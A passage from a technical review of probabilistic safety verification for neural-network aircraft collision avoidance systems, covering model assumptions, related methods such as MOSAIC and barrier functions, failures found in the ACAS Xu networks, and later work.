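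The networks probably reduce the risk by much more than the full test proves. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports simulations of similar systems. The probability of an NMAC with a system, divided by the probability without one, was 0.048 for an early ACAS X and 0.090 for TCAS, whereas the bound for level flight gives a ratio of about 0.8. The encounters differ, so the comparison is loose, but a gap this large suggests that the bound is still much too conservative, even after the ten-day computation.

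### How conservative is the model?

Katz and colleagues describe their response model as "conservative", citing its one-second delay and 20% chance of accelerating the wrong way. They planned to analyse other response models. "Conservative" describes some parts of their model better than others.

The delay is short by the standards of the field. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that TCAS assumes the pilot takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at $g/4$. In the 2021 model, the response starts after one second, and the average acceleration after an ordinary advisory is also $g/4$ in the correct direction, even counting the seconds when the pilot accelerates the wrong way. For a pilot who then climbs at 1,500 ft/min, responding four seconds earlier adds 100 ft of altitude, which is the entire vertical limit for an NMAC.

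Wrong-way errors in the model are frequent but brief, because each second is independent of the last. Over ten seconds of alerts, the probability of at least one wrong-way second is 89%. The probability of five in a row from a given moment is $0.2^5$, or 0.00032. Real mistakes tend to last longer. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one pilot descended on an air traffic controller's instructions while TCAS was advising a climb. If one pilot in a hundred misunderstood an advisory and flew the wrong way for five seconds, such errors would be about 30 times as common as in the model.

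Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's model keeps track of which advisory, if any, each simulated pilot is following. A pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory starts to do so with probability 1/6 each second, so 40% of pilots are still not responding after five chances. In one version of the model, a pilot who receives a reversed advisory keeps following the old one with probability 3/4 each second, so 24% are still following it after five seconds.

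Such differences affect the results. When Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer designed a system for pilots with a fixed delay and then tested it on pilots with random delays, the NMAC rate rose by 142%. Katz and colleagues' method could in principle include a pilot's memory in the state, but this would require more cells. The two versions of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's model have 13 and 49 combinations of advisory and response, while VerticalCAS has nine previous advisories.

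The method requires a finite number of outcomes, so the model allows only three accelerations for each aircraft. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer drew accelerations from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s², both for the other aircraft and for the ownship when its pilot was not following an advisory. When there is no alert, the ownship's acceleration varies almost three times as much in the 2021 model. This makes the controller's job harder, but it also scatters aircraft that would otherwise have met, so more randomness is not always the cautious choice. With 3 ft/s² for both aircraft, the calculation for a system that never alerts gives 0.13 instead of 0.059.

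The model assumes that the networks always receive the exact state, but real altitude reports are rounded and bearings are hard to measure. Julian and Kochenderfer tried adding sensor error to their reachability analysis of HorizontalCAS, the version that advises turns, by widening each cell by 5% of the distance to the intruder. ReluVal took about 100 times longer, and the safety proof failed because the networks could keep switching between strong left and strong right turns in many cells.

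The intruder in the model drifts at random and never tries to avoid the ownship. This assumption is cautious if the real intruder has a compatible system, because the two aircraft then coordinate so that one goes up and the other down. According to the 2025 survey, TCAS reduces collision risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it and about 62 when both have it and their pilots respond. The assumption may not be cautious if the intruder manoeuvres without coordination, because it may go the same way as the ownship or accelerate harder than the model's limit of $g/8$.

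Finally, the time to horizontal conflict counts down by exactly one second per step. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer let both aircraft accelerate at random horizontally, computed a probability for each possible time to conflict, and weighted the table's scores by those probabilities. The fixed countdown is pessimistic because the aircraft always lose horizontal separation, which many real encounters avoid. However, it also rules out any turn that would make the conflict happen sooner, which is optimistic.

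The countdown also ends the encounter too early, because the 2021 model counts an NMAC only at the moment when horizontal separation is lost. Two aircraft that approach head-on at a combined 1,000 ft/s are within 500 ft of each other for only a second, but if one overtakes the other at a relative speed of 50 ft/s, they can stay that close for 20 seconds. If one climbs or descends into the other during that time, the event does not count towards the 0.0605. Julian and Kochenderfer's reachability analysis did cover this period.

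## Related methods, later work and reception

In May 2020, four months before Katz and colleagues submitted their 2021 paper, Bacci and Parker presented a method with the same basic approach in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, also groups states into boxes, builds an MDP over them, and computes an upper bound on a neural network controller's probability of failure. The 2021 paper does not cite Bacci and Parker's work.

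### MOSAIC

In MOSAIC, the only randomness comes from faults in executing the controller's actions. A fault model lists the possible outcomes of a chosen action, such as failing or running twice, and their probabilities. The slippery floor fits this scheme because "up" turns into each of the other three moves with probability 0.1. The aircraft model fits less well because the intruder accelerates at random whatever the ownship does.

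The two methods also construct their boxes differently. Katz and colleagues divide the whole state space into cells and round every landing region to those cells. MOSAIC starts from boxes of initial states, divides each into parts where the network always takes the same action, and moves each part forward one step. Each moved part becomes a new box, wherever it lies, and the process repeats until a box touches a failure state or the time limit runs out.

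Keeping the moved boxes avoids much of the rounding error. In the long corridor described earlier, a step to the right moves the box from 3–4.5 to 4–5.5, and MOSAIC would continue from there instead of returning the agent to its old cell. However, the number of boxes grows with the number of steps, while a fixed set of cells takes up the same memory for 40 steps as for seven. The aircraft model has nine outcomes per step, so a single starting box could lead to $9^7$, or 4.8 million, boxes after seven steps (fewer if some coincide).

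Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC over at most seven steps, on a pendulum with two state variables and on a cart that balances a pole, with four. Each action had a 20% chance of running twice. The pendulum's MDP had up to 160,000 states at first and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and the cart's had up to 75,000. On a four-core PC, the computations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart. The bound was zero for some of the pendulum's starting states and close to zero for a large share of the cart's. The simplified aircraft test covered 40 steps in under two hours, though on a different problem and with five cores.

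MOSAIC also refines differently. If the bound for a starting box is above a chosen threshold, it splits that box and rebuilds everything that follows from it. Katz and colleagues split any cell, at any point in the encounter, where the possible landing cells or actions differ enough in risk. However, MOSAIC avoids the convergence problem in the 2021 algorithm because it bounds the risk only within a fixed number of steps.

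### Continuous noise

Both methods need a finite list of outcomes, while real accelerations vary continuously. A common way to handle continuous noise is an interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. To build one, the analyst cuts the range of the noise into pieces. Let $p_j$ be the probability of piece $j$, and $R_j$ the region where the system may land if it starts anywhere in cell $c$, takes action $a$ and receives noise from that piece. The probability of moving to cell $c'$ then satisfies

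$$\sum_{j:\,R_j \subseteq c'} p_j \;\le\; T(c' \mid c,a) \;\le\; \sum_{j:\,R_j \cap c' \neq \emptyset} p_j$$

The lower bound counts the pieces that certainly lead to $c'$, and the upper bound counts those that might. The analysis then uses the most dangerous set of probabilities that fall within their intervals and sum to one.

*Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) shows with a small example that these bounds can be loose. The example has six cells and noise divided into five equally likely pieces. No piece has a landing region that fits inside a single cell, so all the lower bounds are zero. The intervals therefore allow the system to move to the first three cells with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, and never to the others. But one piece of the noise always leads to the fifth or sixth cell, so the probabilities of those two cells must add up to at least 1/5. The interval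 MDP leaves out this constraint because it bounds each cell separately. If the first three cells are dangerous, the computed risk is too high.

One remedy is to add bounds for groups of cells, which slows each step of the computation. The other is to keep the probability of each piece of noise fixed and take the worst case only over the cells in that piece's landing region. Gracia and Lahijanian call this a set-valued MDP. They prove that, for the same cells and noise pieces, its bounds are at least as tight as those of the alternatives. It also does not require solving a linear program at every step.

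Katz and colleagues' 2021 transition rule already has this set-valued form, so an interval MDP on the same cells would not have improved their bound.

The set-valued form would also let their method handle continuous accelerations. The analysis could divide each aircraft's acceleration distribution into, say, ten pieces and treat each piece as an outcome with a slightly larger landing region. A normal distribution has no limits, but the analysis could count extreme accelerations as failures. Counting those beyond four standard deviations for one aircraft would add at most 0.25 percentage points to the bound over 40 steps. Computing time would be a bigger problem, because ten pieces per aircraft give 100 outcomes per step instead of nine, and the full test already took ten days.

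### Doing without cells

A barrier function bounds the risk without dividing the state space. It assigns a number $B(s) \ge 0$ to every state, with $B(s) \ge 1$ in the unsafe ones, and its average value must not rise from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$ is then at most $B(s)$. If the probability were higher, the unsafe states alone would raise the average above its starting value, $B(s)$.

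Finding a barrier function that gives a useful bound is difficult. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) give the example of a point that starts within 0.25 of zero, moves at random with a standard deviation of 0.1 per step, and must stay within 1 of zero for ten steps. Using a fourth-degree polynomial barrier function that may rise slightly at each step, they prove that the risk of leaving this range is at most 17%. A standard approximation puts the true risk at about 1%, even from the worst starting point.

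Laurenti and Lahijanian prove that bounds based on cells approach the true probability as the cells shrink, provided that the transition probabilities vary smoothly with the state. A model with three fixed accelerations does not strictly meet this condition. Laurenti and Lahijanian find no such guarantee for barrier functions of this kind, though cells take more computing time.

Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, chose barrier functions partly to avoid long computation times, such as MOSAIC's 50 minutes for seven steps. They train a second neural network to serve as the barrier and then check that it meets the required conditions. On four standard control problems with noisy sensors, finding a barrier that guarantees a minimum probability of staying safe forever took between 5 and 39 minutes. They also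 compute an upper bound on that probability, which the 2021 method does not provide, so a user can see how loose the guarantee is. However, they assume that the controller's output changes continuously with the state, which is not true of a controller that switches between nine advisories.

### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Researchers have also found actual failures using methods without probabilities. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, studied the 45 networks that compress the horizontal ACAS Xu table. They assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Even under these favorable conditions, the system produced NMACs.

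Their method rounds the aircraft's state to a grid before the network receives it. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each one without a verification tool. The search starts from every possible NMAC and works backwards to see whether the encounter could have begun outside the system's range of 60,760 ft. When it finds such a path, it replays the encounter without the rounding to check whether the original networks also fail.

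The first failures usually appeared in less than a minute. In one, a faster intruder approached from behind while the ownship was moving clear of its path, and the network turned the ownship back into it. The rounded system was provably safe when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but the original networks failed in an encounter at 964 ft/s.

Bak and Tran tested different networks from those Katz and colleagues tested. The ACAS Xu networks advise turns instead of climbs and descents, and they are larger, with six layers of 50 units each compared with five layers of 25. The collisions Bak and Tran found therefore do not contradict the 2021 bound, which allows for some NMACs anyway. The collisions also do not show that compression caused the problem, because Bak and Tran did not test the original table.

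They also measured how often random simulation finds such failures. When both aircraft started at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 NMACs on average, or about one in 88,000. When the aircraft started at different altitudes and converged, most batches of 1.5 million contained none. These are not rates for real traffic, because the starting states were spread evenly over the operating range, but they show that a controller can be judged "unsafe" because of rare failures.

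Bak and Tran draw a different lesson from the intruder approaching from behind, which is that a system can look good on average and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. The 2021 method avoids part of this problem because its bound holds for each starting state separately. If an NMAC was nearly certain from some state under the motion model, the bound for that state could not be as low as 6%.

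### Closed-loop proofs in 2026

The rounding made Bak and Tran's proofs much faster. They proved the rounded system safe in about a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors, at the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for HorizontalCAS. The earlier proof had taken 227 processor-hours for smaller networks. The new proof covers only a system that includes the rounding, but a manufacturer could build the rounding into the product.

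For networks without rounding, size is still the main difficulty. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call scalability "the central obstacle" and compare six tools on 12 problems from a 2025 competition. The tools compute which states can be reached from a given starting region over a fixed number of steps, so they do not have to divide the whole state space into cells. They can therefore attempt problems with up to 12 state variables, far too many for a grid.

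Their own tool, CLIPPER, solved 10 of the 12 problems, and the next best tool solved eight. In four of those 10, the safety requirement does not hold, and "solved" means that the tool computed the reachable states. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that do hold, taking between half a second and 14 minutes. No tool solved the other two problems, a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a docking spacecraft with four.

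For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues instead pair the network with a "safety net", a lookup table that stores the correct advisory for every grid point where the network would get it wrong. The network alone reproduces at least 97% of the original table. For VerticalCAS, the network and safety net together take up less than a tenth of the original table's space. This method guarantees that the system gives the same advisory as the table at every grid point, but it does not show how often an aircraft following the table would have an NMAC.

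### A camera in place of exact measurements

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) next extended the analysis of cells to a controller that takes only images as input. The controller is a neural network that steers a taxiing Cessna using a camera on its right wing. The aircraft's state is described by its distance from the centreline and its heading error, but the network receives a 128-pixel image, so its inputs cannot be divided into cells.

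They therefore trained a second network, a generator, to stand in for the camera. It takes the two state variables and two extra numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a centreline dash is visible, and produces a plausible image. They trained a third network to distinguish generated images from the training images, and trained the generator to produce images that this third network misclassifies. Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs, which existing verification tools can handle.

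The training data were 10,000 flight simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway, covering positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and heading errors up to 30 degrees. The best image generators have a structure that most verification tools cannot process, so the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate one. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, list this among the simplifications that made the analysis possible. Another was shrinking the original 200-by-360-pixel colour images to 8-by-16-pixel greyscale ones.

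The analysis keeps the cell recursion from the 2021 method, but instead of computing probabilities, it determines whether the aircraft can reach an unsafe cell from a given cell. It guaranteed that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and bring it close to the centre within a few seconds. This guarantee covers every image that the generator can produce, but not necessarily every image that a camera could record.

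To estimate the gap, Katz and colleagues used a verification tool to find, for each training image, the closest image the generator could produce for the same state. Small distances mean that the generator covers the training data well. This check cannot reveal conditions missing from the training data. If no training image shows snow on the runway, the distances can be small even if the generator never produces snow, and the guarantee would not cover a snowy day.

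The result also depends on how often the controller acts. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, point out that the analysis assumed one steering command per second. More frequent commands normally improve control, but they shrink the area that this kind of analysis can prove safe. This is because, as in the corridor example, the analysis rounds to whole cells after each command, even though the aircraft moves less between commands. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the controller in each region with a simple linear formula plus a margin of error, so that they could analyse steering that is updated continuously.

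### Citations and Katz's later work

As of February 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, listed ten citations of the 2021 paper. It counts only the references that publishers send it, so the full number is probably higher. The clearest reuse is in the taxiing study by Katz's own group. Zhi and colleagues, who work on the same problem, discuss MOSAIC as an earlier way to compute safety probabilities but do not cite Katz's method.

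Katz's 2025 survey of aircraft collision avoidance does not cite it either, although the survey's 123 references include two of Julian and Kochenderfer's papers on verifying the networks. The survey focuses on techniques that regulators have accepted, so the omission is not evidence that she has changed her mind about the method. She has continued to work on closed-loop verification and co-wrote a 2026 paper, *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, with Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett.

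In the survey, Katz and colleagues write that developers typically validate collision avoidance systems with simulations and flight tests. Simulations can cover far more situations than flight tests, but the probability of a rare failure is hard to estimate. If the probability of an NMAC were one in a billion, a reliable estimate would take billions of simulated encounters. Developers can reduce this number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and correcting the estimate afterwards. They can also use reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failures. Katz and colleagues cite *Algorithms for Validation*, a 2026 textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz, Corso and Moss, for these techniques.

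Katz and colleagues give formal methods a smaller place in the survey, as a way to get guarantees that simulation cannot provide. They say that such methods consider all possible outcomes "under a set of assumptions". Their neural network example checks a single decision, much like the one in Katz's thesis defence. They credit the early work on the ACAS X networks with helping to start the field of neural network verification.

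They consider flight tests essential because simulations may miss some of the complexity of real operations. Before regulators accepted ACAS Xa, its developers flew 279 scripted encounters and then operated the system across the United States for nine months. The nine-month trial led to changes in the alerts that warn pilots of nearby traffic and in the software that tracks other aircraft. An analysis like the one from 2021 assumes exact measurements, so it could not have found the tracking problems.
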